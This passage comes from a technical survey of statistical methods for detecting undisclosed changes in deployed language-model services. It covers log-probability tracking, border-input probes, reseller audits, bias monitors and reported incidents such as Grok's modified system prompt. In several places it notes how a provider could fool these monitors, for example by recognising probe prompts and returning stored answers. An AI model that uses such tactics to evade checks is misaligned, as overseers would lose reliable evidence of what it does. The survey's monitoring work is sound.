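where p_i(t) and q_i(t) are the old and new probabilities of token t at position i. Such a test compares each position separately. Suppose a model used to answer "yes, safe" half the time and "no, unsafe" the other half, and now answers "yes, unsafe" or "no, safe". Every word is as common in its position as before, so MMD² is zero. This is the same weakness that column-by-column monitors have with tables of data.

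A test that finds no difference is also weak evidence about prompts outside the sample. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used model equality testing as a second check on three unofficial resellers. They caution that failing to find a difference does not prove that a reseller is serving the right model.

Another approach reduces each answer to a few simple features. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, asked five OpenAI models, four of them since retired, to write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They then used Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests to compare the distributions of features such as word count, sentiment and variety of vocabulary. Word count was among the most reliable features and is among the easiest to compute.

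A provider might replace a model while the monitor is still collecting answers, so Dima and colleagues also compared mixtures of texts from an older model and its successor. The table shows how often each test distinguished two mixtures, depending on the difference in their shares of texts from the newer model.

| Test | Texts per sample | 5% difference | 3% difference | 2% difference | 1% difference |
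|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 11,000 | 100% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Word count | 22,000 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| Sentiment | 22,000 | 100% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| All features, with Bonferroni correction | 22,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of features, so testing many features does not produce extra false alarms. It lowers sensitivity a little, but the operator does not have to guess which feature will change. Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values for word count, sentiment and vocabulary, did equally well in these tests. It assumes the three features are independent, which is doubtful for texts of very different lengths. A joint Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the same three features did much worse. With 22,000 texts, it detected a 5% difference only 5% of the time.

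The failures at 1% occurred because the samples were too small. If two mixtures differ by a share δ, their cumulative distributions differ by at most δ, even for a feature that separates the two models perfectly. With 22,000 texts in each sample, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic has to reach about 1.3% to be significant at the 5% level. Detecting a 1% difference would take about 37,000 texts per sample, even with a perfect feature. Adjacent mixtures also appear to have shared most of their texts, which would make them vary less than independent samples and probably explains the sudden drops from 97% to 0%. Independent samples would give a more gradual decline and some alarms by chance.

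In a separate experiment, Dima and colleagues changed the system prompt of Meta's Llama 3 70B to say that it was the darkest and saddest LLM ever, but that it should ignore this description. Across 3,000 book reviews, the average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, a difference far too large to be chance, although individual reviews looked ordinary. A matching description of the model as the brightest and happiest LLM also lowered the average, to 0.48. The test therefore detected that the system prompt had changed, but inferring the new instruction from the direction of the shift would have given the wrong answer for the second prompt.

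### The log probabilities of one token

Generating thousands of texts every day is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues reduced the cost by requesting only one token and using the model's probabilities for that token position instead of the token itself. Some services return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens with each answer. A single answer then shows how likely each of those tokens was, which would otherwise take many random answers to estimate.

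Their method, log-probability tracking, sends the letter "x" N times in each period and averages the log probability of each token. If a token is missing from one answer's list, the method assigns it the lowest value in that list, since its real value cannot be higher. The statistic is the average absolute difference between the old and new averages,

S = (1/K) Σ_i |ā_i(old) − ā_i(new)|,

where K is the number of different tokens seen. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

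To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model, and applied it to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Some versions were fine-tuned (trained further) for 1 to 512 steps, with one real conversation per step. Others were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The remaining versions had random noise added to their weights or some weights set to zero. The researchers mixed their requests with simulated traffic so that the log probabilities would fluctuate as they do on a busy server.

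They compared log-probability tracking with model equality testing and with a monitor that tracked accuracy on 100 algebra questions. The table reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that comparing the original model with an altered one gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Each test used ten answers per prompt from each side of the comparison.

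| Method | Prompts | Output per answer | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 1 | 1 token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 100 | 5 tokens | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 | 50 tokens | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and on sending each prompt once an hour, so collecting the ten answers for one side of a test takes ten hours. The intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, and the two methods differ most clearly in cost. Log-probability tracking was also better at detecting very small changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when about 0.1% of the weights had been set to zero, while the algebra questions needed 6% and model equality testing needed 50% to reach the same AUC. Chauvin and colleagues report that log-probability tracking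 could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect with every method. In the smallest model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning, and it took 256 LoRA steps to move them as far as that one ordinary step. So the number of training steps is a poor measure of how much a model has changed.

The choice of prompt hardly mattered. Among 16 prompts, the longest, with 33 tokens, had an AUC only about 0.01 higher than the letter "x". Fine-tuning usually alters all of a model's weights, so its effects appear even in answers unrelated to the training data. A change outside the model, such as a new filter that blocks questions about one topic, is much less likely to affect answers on other topics. TinyChange does not include such changes.

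An average AUC also doesn't measure how well a method works at the threshold an operator would use. AUC gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate, but an hourly monitor needs one far below 5%.

Log-probability tracking also has practical limits. Only 164 of the 710 services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. A provider could shorten answers by raising the probability of stopping, which might leave the first token unchanged. It could also recognise the letter "x" as a test and return stored values.

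### Inputs on the border between two answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method that needs only the returned tokens. It looks for "border inputs", on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output.

An example with two tokens shows why such inputs are chosen. If their logits differ by g, the probability of the leading token at temperature T is 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)). Suppose the tokens are tied, and a small change to the model creates a gap of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the leading token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take a very large sample to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to 99.995%. If the gap had already been 1, the model would have returned the same token almost every time at these low temperatures, both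 before and after the change.

More generally, suppose a small change moves the logit of each token i by Δz_i. The strength of the evidence in one answer, measured as a squared signal-to-noise ratio, is

SNR² = Var(Δz) / T²,

where the variance is over the tokens the model might choose. If only one token has any real chance, the variance falls to zero faster than T² does, and a small change becomes undetectable. If two tokens are tied and their logits move by different amounts, the variance stays above zero while T² shrinks, so the ratio grows without limit. A change that moved both logits equally would preserve the tie and remain invisible.

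B3IT finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. If two tokens are exactly tied, three requests have a 1 − 2 × (½)³ = 75% chance of producing both. Computers round logits, which makes exact ties more common than they would be if logits could take any value, and the fluctuations described earlier can tip a near-tie either way. For each model, Chauvin and colleagues tested 20,000 candidate prompts and found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs.

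In theory, the monitor can raise an alarm when a token appears in one sample but not the other, but this rule needs enough answers in both samples. If a probe's two tokens are still tied, three new answers will all be the same token a quarter of the time. With five such probes, the rule would raise a false alarm in 76% of tests. The experiments instead measured the total variation distance between old and new answers and averaged it over five probes, with 50 reference answers and three new answers for each. If all five ties were exact, an unchanged model would return the same token three times on every probe in (¼)⁵, or about 0.1%, of tests. With hourly tests, that would happen about nine times a year.

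On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly tests costing $2.20 a year. Model equality testing reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. Both of these model equality testing results used a temperature of zero. The earlier comparison, in which the method reached only 0.67 at $146 a year, used a temperature of 1 and fewer models. For a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was 0.87.

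B3IT does not work on every service. Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 commercial services and found at least one border input on 73% of them after trying 1,000 prompts, and on 78% after trying 2,000 and allowing for models that reason before they answer. Two services hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers could not see the first token it produced. Border inputs found for one model did not work on another, although they often worked across providers serving the same model. After detecting a change, the operator has to find new border inputs, because an input is no longer especially sensitive once its tie has broken.

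### Auditing a reseller with five questions

The same comparison can test whether two services run the same model at a given time. Some companies resell access to other developers' models, and a dishonest reseller could secretly substitute a cheaper one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a reseller's answers with those from a trusted source, such as the developer's own service.

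The five probes each ask the model to make an arbitrary choice from a small set of options, such as letters, numbers or colours, and models differ in which options they prefer. The auditor stores 1,000 reference answers to each probe and later collects 50 per probe from the reseller, 250 in total. For each probe, a chi-squared test compares how often each option appears in the two sets and gives a p-value p_j. Answers that do not follow the format count as an extra option, so a change in how well the model follows instructions can also reveal a substitution.

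A large difference on one probe could disappear in an ordinary average, so the method combines the p-values with a Cauchy transformation:

C = (1/5) Σ_j tan[π(½ − p_j)], and p = ½ − arctan(C)/π.

If one probe has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have 0.5, the combined value is 0.005. Probes without any evidence therefore weaken the result but do not hide it. A p-value close to 1, however, can hide it. The published algorithm assigns p_j = 1 when both services always choose the same option, and the transformation turns this into negative infinity. If the algorithm were implemented exactly as published, one such probe would cancel all the evidence from the other four. Leaving that probe out of the average would avoid the problem.

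Miao and colleagues tested 16 models from 10 families, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in all 240 combinations of a claimed model and a substitute. In the hardest case, Tencent's Hy3 in place of GLM-5.3, the average p-value was about 0.005, so at most about 10% of those audits could have had a p-value above 0.05. For the four models in their cost analysis, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus at most $0.96 for a reusable reference.

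For these four models, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. But this figure gives equal weight to each of the 16 models that might be answering, only one of which is the claimed model. A false-alarm rate of 8% would lower it by only half a percentage point, so it reflects how often the audit catches substitutions much more than how often it wrongly flags an honest reseller.

The audit can falsely accuse a reseller of substituting a model, because the reseller may serve the right model with different settings. Miao and colleagues made 26 changes to the settings of the four models without replacing the models. Minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit, set off an alarm in up to 31% of cases for Claude and more often for some of the others. Moderate changes, such as asking for lowercase answers, set off an alarm in at least 99% of audits of DeepSeek. These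 alarms are correct for an operator who wants to know whether the service behaves differently, but they do not prove that the reseller has substituted another model.

The stored answers can also help identify a substitute. If the reseller sends a share π of requests to model s and the rest to the claimed model, the expected frequency of each option is

(1 − π) × its frequency for the claimed model + π × its frequency for model s.

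The auditor chooses the s and π that make the observed answers most probable. In simulations where every request went to the substitute, this identified the right model 63% of the time with one answer per probe and 99.9% of the time with ten. When half the requests went to the substitute, the typical error in the estimate of π was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per probe and 3 points with 200. The simulations drew answers from the same stored frequencies that the method used to identify the model, and the true substitute was always among the candidates. A real reseller could also recognise the five questions and send only those to the genuine model.

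### Averages that hide opposite changes

Fixing the inputs removes one source of confusion, but a probe monitor can still miss changes that its statistic doesn't measure. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) provides an example with a monitor for political and religious bias. The monitor adapts a test that Levin and colleagues designed to check whether two services use the same system prompt.

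The monitor asks five open questions several times, for instance about the role of government in reducing inequality. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and averages all the embeddings from each period. The statistic is the cosine similarity of the two averages,

cos(μ₁, μ₂) = μ₁ · μ₂ / (‖μ₁‖ ‖μ₂‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A permutation test, with shuffling within each question, determines whether the similarity is unusually low.

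Kröger and Barkett tried this on several models by adding instructions to the system prompt, such as telling the model to answer as a Christian or as a believer in a conspiracy theory without mentioning it. Their results add up to 444 detections among 454 changed prompts and 5 false alarms among 196 comparisons without a change. All of these instructions pushed the answers towards a particular point of view, which moves the average.

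A monitor that compares the average embeddings of old and new answers by cosine similarity may miss a change that pushes answers in opposite directions. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the second of which measures political leaning, and the model used to give only neutral answers, at (1, 0). It then starts to give strongly left-wing answers, at (1, −1), half the time and strongly right-wing answers, at (1, 1), the other half. The average is still (1, 0), so the cosine similarity between the old and new averages is 1. If the old and new samples are the same size, the monitor would raise an alarm about as often as if nothing had changed.

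Averaging over all the questions can also hide a change. If the model swapped its answers to the first and second questions, every answer to those two questions would be wrong, but the complete set of answers and the average embedding would stay the same. This is like the swapped employment codes in the loan example. Comparing the answers to each question separately would reveal the swap. Detecting the polarised answers would require a statistic that also responds to their spread, such as MMD with a Gaussian kernel, and probably more answers per question.

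Kröger and Barkett are more concerned about the opposite problem, that the test reacts to trivial changes. They note that Levin and colleagues could detect even spelling mistakes in a system prompt. The same monitor can therefore raise an alarm over a spelling mistake and miss a model that has become polarised.

### How many probes, and which ones

The single letter "x" works as a probe for changes that affect almost every answer. Many changes are narrower. If the model's behaviour has changed on a share q of inputs, and the operator draws m probes at random from normal use, the probability that none of them falls in the affected share is

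(1 − q)^m.

If a change affects 1% of inputs, the probability that every probe misses it is 0.37 with 100 probes and 0.05 with 300. If a change affects 0.1% of inputs, reducing that probability to 0.05 takes about 3,000 probes. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of including at least one affected input requires about 3/q probes, where q is the fraction of inputs affected.

Including an affected input among the probes does not guarantee an alarm. If the test detects the change in each affected probe only half the time, independently of the others, the chance of missing a change that affects 1% of inputs with 300 probes rises from 5% to 22%. When only one of the 300 probes changes, the average over all of them moves by just 1/300 of that change. Testing each probe separately can make the change easier to detect, but each test then needs a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms.

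Sending the same 100 probes every night does not improve coverage, because a change that affects none of them on the first night will still affect none of them a year later. The lender could instead record answers to 3,000 probes while the model is in its normal state, and send a different 100 of them each night. The chance of missing a change that affects 1% of inputs is then about 5% after three nights. The lender has to record all 3,000 reference answers in advance, because it may be impossible to collect more once the provider has replaced the old model.

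Targeted probes test inputs where a change is thought to be likely or would do the most harm. If 1% of the lender's applicants are self-employed farmers, 100 random probes will include only one of them on average, but the lender can easily write 20 such applications. Border inputs are also targeted probes, chosen for their sensitivity, and the questions about politics and religion are chosen for their subject. The formula above does not apply to a targeted set. Such a set may also contain no inputs from another affected group, and including some random probes reduces this risk.

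Pairs of inputs that differ in one factor can show what has changed. Suppose the lender sends two applications that are identical except that one has high debts. They score 2% and 12%, a difference of 10 percentage points. If the software drops the debt field, the difference becomes zero. If a new version adds one point to every score, the difference stays at 10, although both scores have changed. The lender should therefore track the individual scores as well as the difference. A single pair is not enough when the effect of one factor depends on another. In the sign-product example, changing X₁ from −1 to +1 raises the answer when X₂ is +1 and lowers it when X₂ is −1. Four probes, one for each combination, cover the whole rule, and reversing the rule changes all four answers.

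A probe set also becomes less useful as it ages. New kinds of applicants may appear who resemble none of the probes, and a provider may learn to recognise the old probes and treat them differently. When replacing probes, the operator should send the old and new ones together for a while. If the answers to the old probes show no change during that period, the operator can be more confident in using the answers to the new probes as a reference. If the operator replaced the whole set at once, they could not tell whether the model had changed on the same day.

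### From a detected change to a harmful one

A small p-value shows that a difference is unlikely to be chance, but it does not measure how large or important the difference is. With enough answers, even a change in logit rounding caused by new hardware can become statistically significant. Sensitive methods such as log-probability tracking and B3IT make this more likely, since they can detect a single step of fine-tuning that users would probably never notice. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change because it can affect the reproducibility of research. A lender deciding whether to suspend its model also needs to know how large and important the change is.

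A lender could begin by setting a minimum size for changes that count, in units that matter to the business. For example, it might ignore score changes of less than half a percentage point unless they move an applicant across the threshold for a higher interest rate. Setting a minimum is harder for a statistic such as the average difference in log probabilities, which has no fixed relation to answer quality. Raju's comparison of language models before and after further training showed the same problem with distances between representations, because a large distance did not imply a loss of accuracy.

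Chauvin and colleagues suggest using log-probability tracking as a cheap first test, followed by a more expensive investigation if it detects a change. The lender could rescore several thousand recent applications to find out which groups the change affects, then compare the new scores with the latest known outcomes to see whether the new model is better or worse. A narrow but harmful change may not affect any of the probes, so the lender would still need to check some live decisions even when the probes show no change.

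## Changes and monitoring practice observed in deployed systems

The best-known comparison of versions of a deployed chatbot is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. The tasks included mathematics, programming, medical exam questions, opinion surveys and visual puzzles. When asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

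Many readers took these figures as evidence that GPT-4 had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "composite" would score zero. When they tested composite numbers, each model mostly gave the same answer regardless of the number. Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to the test. GPT-4's accuracy on the full set fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, which suggests that the March version did better than guessing but the June version barely did.

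The drop in programming scores had a simpler cause. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the test ran each answer with the marks included. The result shows a change in the input-output relationship that would have broken any software that ran the answers directly, but it does not show that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. An operator could have detected both changes without knowing any correct answers, by counting how often the model answered "prime" and how often its code began with a formatting mark.

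Chauvin and colleagues point out that the two versions were openly different releases, so the study measured the effects of a known change. Finding unannounced changes requires repeated testing, which is expensive with benchmarks. Chauvin and colleagues describe DailyBench, a project that ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day. It ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Unannounced changes in live services

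Log-probability tracking needs only one token per request, which makes it cheap enough to run continuously. Chauvin and colleagues ran it hourly for more than four months on 189 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular provider. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The fourth column of the table shows the total tracking time, summed across each provider's endpoints.

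| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Years of tracking | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
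| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A provider can still alter the software, hardware or numerical precision with which it runs these models, so they may be less stable than users expect. Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, which explains part of the imbalance. If we count the endpoints of OpenAI, xAI and Azure as closed models and the rest as open, open models changed about once a year and closed ones about once every four years.

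Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 changes were real. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about some of the earlier ones. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without a list of true changes, the researchers could not calculate a false-alarm rate or the share of changes they missed. They probably missed some small changes because their alarm threshold was high.

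The flagged changes also differed in importance. On one Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. On a Crusoe endpoint, a different token became the most likely answer. Chauvin and colleagues did not measure whether any model became less accurate.

A provider can also make this kind of monitoring harder without intending to. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter. A monitor that requested a single token would have stopped working. At the prices used earlier, requesting 16 tokens would raise the yearly cost of hourly monitoring only from $0.14 to about $1.70.

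### Faults that users noticed first

Providers know when they change their own software, but they may not know how the change affects the answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three overlapping faults in the software that served Anthropic's Claude models in August and early September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8% of requests, but the share grew after a routine load-balancing change on 29 August and reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

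The other two faults began in late August. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an answer to an English question might contain Thai or Chinese characters. The other came from a compiler error that interfered with selecting the most probable tokens.

Anthropic used benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, and released changes to small groups of users first, but none of these revealed the faults. According to Anthropic, its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware, which made the evidence look inconsistent. User complaints eventually prompted the investigation, although the first ones, in early August, were hard to distinguish from the usual level. Privacy rules then slowed the diagnosis by limiting which conversations engineers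 could read.

A benchmark could easily miss the first fault, as a rough calculation shows. If misrouted requests were 20 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower overall accuracy by 0.16 points. On a 10,000-question benchmark where the model scores 80%, the standard error is 0.4 points, so a fall that small could not be distinguished from sampling noise. In the hour when 16% of requests were affected, accuracy would have fallen by 3.2 points, or eight standard errors, but only a benchmark run on the live system during that hour would have recorded it. Anthropic said afterwards that it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

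This fault depended on which server received a request, so repeating the same question could reveal it, unlike a change that affects only certain questions. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of going to a misconfigured server, 100 identical requests would have a 55% chance of producing at least one affected answer. However, Anthropic's routing tended to send later requests in a conversation to the same server, so a monitor that sent all 100 requests in one conversation might have tested only one healthy server.

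Users also exposed changes to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached Grok users on the social network X. Two were later attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update. In May, for example, users noticed that Grok was bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. Probes sent to xAI's separate service for developers would probably have missed this, because the modified prompt was in the version on X.

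### Changes that leave no record

These incidents became public because people could see that something was wrong. A reader notices Chinese characters in an English answer, but an applicant can't tell that a loan score is ten points too high. Companies also choose which incidents to describe. Suppose a service has 10 obvious and 30 subtle harmful changes in a year, and users notice nine of the obvious ones and three of the subtle ones. Even if the company publishes all 12, obvious changes make up 75% of the published incidents but only 25% of the harmful changes.

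The same bias makes average detection delays look too short, because published incidents include only the changes that somebody eventually found. A year without reported incidents may mean that the system was stable or that the monitors could not detect what changed.

Comparing the results of two monitors that work in different ways gives a rough estimate of how many changes both missed. Suppose one finds 20 changes, the other finds 15, and 10 changes appear in both sets. The second monitor has found half of the first monitor's changes. If it also finds half of all changes, there were 30 in total, and the two together missed five. But this estimate assumes that the monitors miss changes independently. Two monitors that both compare inputs would miss every change confined to P(Y|X), and the estimate would not include them.

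The operator can also look for missed changes, since investigating only after alarms shows how many alarms were false but not how many changes went unnoticed. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* recommends checking a sample of cases that raised no alarm, as well as those that did, once true outcomes or expert reviews become available. The lender, for example, would also examine repayments from months without alarms.

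### Eight years of product reviews

Researchers can use old data with known outcomes to check whether a monitor would have warned them before a model failed. *Balancing Efficiency and Sensitivity in Embedding-Based Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning* (Bruin, 2025) did this with Amazon reviews from 2015 to 2023. Any drift in these reviews occurred naturally, whereas Pullu and colleagues injected drift into Trendyol's table.

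Bruin's experiment was an offline replay, although Bruin describes the data as coming from a deployed recommendation system. Bruin took 110,000 public reviews of fashion products, sorted them by date and trained a recommendation model on the earliest ones to predict whether a rating was positive. The model then processed the later reviews in order, while two families of monitor tracked its embeddings. The vector metrics measured how far new embeddings were from a running average of earlier ones. The distribution metrics compared the old and new distributions of each number in the embedding and averaged the differences.

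The AUC in the table measures how well the model ranked positive reviews above negative ones.

| Period | Average vector score | Average distribution score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.992 |
| 2020 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.989 |
| 2021 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.960 |
| 2022–2023 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.620 |

Bruin used a warning threshold of 0.25 for both the vector metrics and the distribution metrics. On average, the vector metrics crossed it 87 days before the AUC began to fall, with a reported spread of 12 days, and the distribution metrics crossed it 34 days after, with a spread of 15 days.

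Part of this difference may come from how the scores are scaled. In a separate experiment, Bruin shuffled the words in texts and rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. With a quarter of the words shuffled, the vector score was already 0.72 and the distribution score was 0.28. A shared threshold therefore favours the vector metrics, and a lower threshold for the distribution metrics might have given an earlier warning. A fairer comparison would set each metric's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate.

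Bruin reports that the vector metrics gave more false positives, but doesn't give the false-positive rate for the replay. That rate matters because any alarm before a decline counts as an early warning, even one caused by noise. There is also little basis for expecting 87 days' warning elsewhere, because Bruin averages over "all performance degradation events" without saying how many there were, and the yearly figures show a single long decline.

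Bruin calls the change concept drift, but the monitors did not use the ratings, so they could respond only to changes in the inputs, such as new customers and products. The replay is therefore evidence that such changes can warn of a loss of accuracy.

### What published monitoring systems measure

Outsiders learn about everyday monitoring mostly from engineers' papers and software companies' websites. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* reviews 94 sources, of which 37 are academic and 57 are other material, including 39 websites for monitoring tools. The reviewers searched four academic databases, the preprint server arXiv and the first 200 Google results, and found 6,860 different items. They kept 60 after reading titles, abstracts and full texts, then added 34 by following references in both directions.

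Sources had to describe monitoring that practitioners had developed or used, or provide other evidence from real deployments. This excluded studies that only reported benchmark tests, which make up much of the research on drift detection. Two reviewers screened the sources independently. They also developed a 25-field data extraction form, tried it on 10 sources, and divided the rest between them, so for most sources only one reviewer extracted the data.

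Of the 15 monitored properties listed on the form, concept drift was the least common. It was recorded for two sources, including CDSeer, the detector that uses a few expert labels. Operational measures such as response times and costs were among the most common, along with changes in the distributions of inputs and outputs.

The reviewers recorded the monitoring of accuracy or error rates as a separate property, "predictive performance", which many more than two sources included. As the loan book shows, an error rate can reveal concept drift, although it can't distinguish it from a change in inputs. Some of the other 92 sources therefore describe monitors that could detect a change in P(Y|X), but developers rarely present a monitor as testing the relationship itself. None of the 15 properties corresponds to a change in the system's answers to the same inputs, so the review gives no figure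 for how many operators monitor P(Ŷ|X).

The review also counts publications rather than deployments, so a company's website counts once however many customers the company has, and a bank that monitors its models but publishes nothing about it is not counted. Fifteen sources reported missing or late outcomes as a problem, and eight offered some way to deal with it.

Evidence that the monitors work is even scarcer. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests on stored data or in controlled conditions, and nine reported an evaluation in live use. Some companies instead publish usage figures. Superwise, for example, reports monitoring more than 10 billion predictions, but that figure doesn't show how many faults the monitor found or how many alarms were false. Such evidence is scarcest for generative AI, where 33 of the 50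 sources were tool websites.

### Monitoring plans for medical AI

Regulation does not guarantee monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review finding that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. This figure measures stated intentions, since developers may monitor their tools without a plan or fail to follow the plan they have. The paper describes current practice as manual and sporadic, and says clinicians often discover a decline in performance only after it has harmed patients. It also warns that an average can hide a decline in one group of patients.

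The paper proposes a sequence of hypothesis tests with known error rates. The first tests look for changes in the patients' data or in the relationship between those data and the outcomes. If they find one, another test checks whether the model's performance has fallen by more than an acceptable amount, τ. Its null hypothesis is

M_before − M_after ≤ τ,

where M is a measure such as accuracy. This lets a hospital ignore a drop that is statistically detectable but too small to matter to patients. If performance has fallen too far, the hospital identifies the affected groups, collects more outcomes from them and recalibrates the model.

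The proposed test for concept drift compares the joint distribution of patient data and outcomes, assuming that the mix of patients has stayed the same. The paper acknowledges that this assumption often fails, and a conditional test would then be safer. Because the performance test runs only after an alarm, a harmful change can also go undetected if the first test misses it. If the first test detects 60% of such changes and the second confirms 80% of those, the two tests together detect 48%.

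A shortage of confirmed outcomes limits every monitoring step that uses them. Suppose a hospital's model was 90% accurate, the hospital will accept a drop of 2 percentage points, and accuracy has fallen to 85%. Even if the hospital knows the earlier accuracy exactly, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 775 patients with confirmed diagnoses to have an 80% chance of detecting that the drop exceeds 2 points. At 20 confirmed diagnoses a week, collecting them would take about nine months. The paper suggests using earlier or cheaper substitutes for the true outcome, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90, but notes that these can be noisy and become less reliable over time.

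## Running several monitors together without too many false alarms

Every monitor misses some changes, so an operator will usually want more than one. Suppose one monitor detects a certain change 60% of the time and another detects it 50% of the time. If they miss it independently and the operator responds to either alarm, the pair detects it 80% of the time. The gain is smaller if they tend to miss the same changes.

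Two monitors that each give a false alarm in 5% of weeks will also give more false alarms together, in up to 10% of weeks. The operator could act only when both raise an alarm, but power in the example would then fall to 30%. That rule would also defeat the purpose of using complementary monitors, since a change in default rates alone should set off only the monitor that uses repayments.

Another option is to merge the scores before testing them. Hallberg Szabadváry reports that averaging the conditional density with a score based on Mahalanobis distance reveals the shift to (20, 10), which the density alone missed. A merged score needs only one test, but merging hides some other shifts. Testing each score separately avoids this but requires a stricter threshold for each test. A test of the p-values' joint distribution could be more powerful, but p-values from the same records depend on each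 other even when nothing has changed, and Hallberg Szabadváry leaves such tests to future research.

### How repeated tests produce false alarms

A weekly test at the 5% level, run on new data each time, has a 93% chance of giving at least one false alarm in a year. Retesting a growing record is less harmful because each test shares most of its data with the one before, but after 50 evenly spaced tests the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is still about 32%. That chance keeps rising with more tests because the standardized average fluctuates and eventually crosses any fixed cut-off. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that the false-alarm rate can reach 100% if data collection never stops. In its simulations, the rate was more than twice the nominal level by 10,000 observations.

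*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated survey experiments with no real effect and computed a p-value after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Across 1,000 simulations, ordinary p-values gave false positives far more than 5% of the time, while p-values designed for repeated checks gave them less than 5% of the time.

The Bonferroni correction works across weeks just as it does across features of a text. A lender that accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year can give each of 52 weekly tests a threshold of 0.05/52, or about 0.001. The 5% limit holds however the tests depend on each other, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. The lender can also split the 5% unequally, giving a larger share to a monitor whose false alarms are easy to investigate.

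### The size of a labelled audit

A stricter threshold means that each test needs more data. Suppose credit officers rework a random sample of the lender's decisions every week from the applicants' original documents. They record an error when the model put someone in the wrong interest band under the lender's own rules. The error rate is normally 5%, and the lender wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%. The usual normal approximation gives the number of cases as

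n = [(z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

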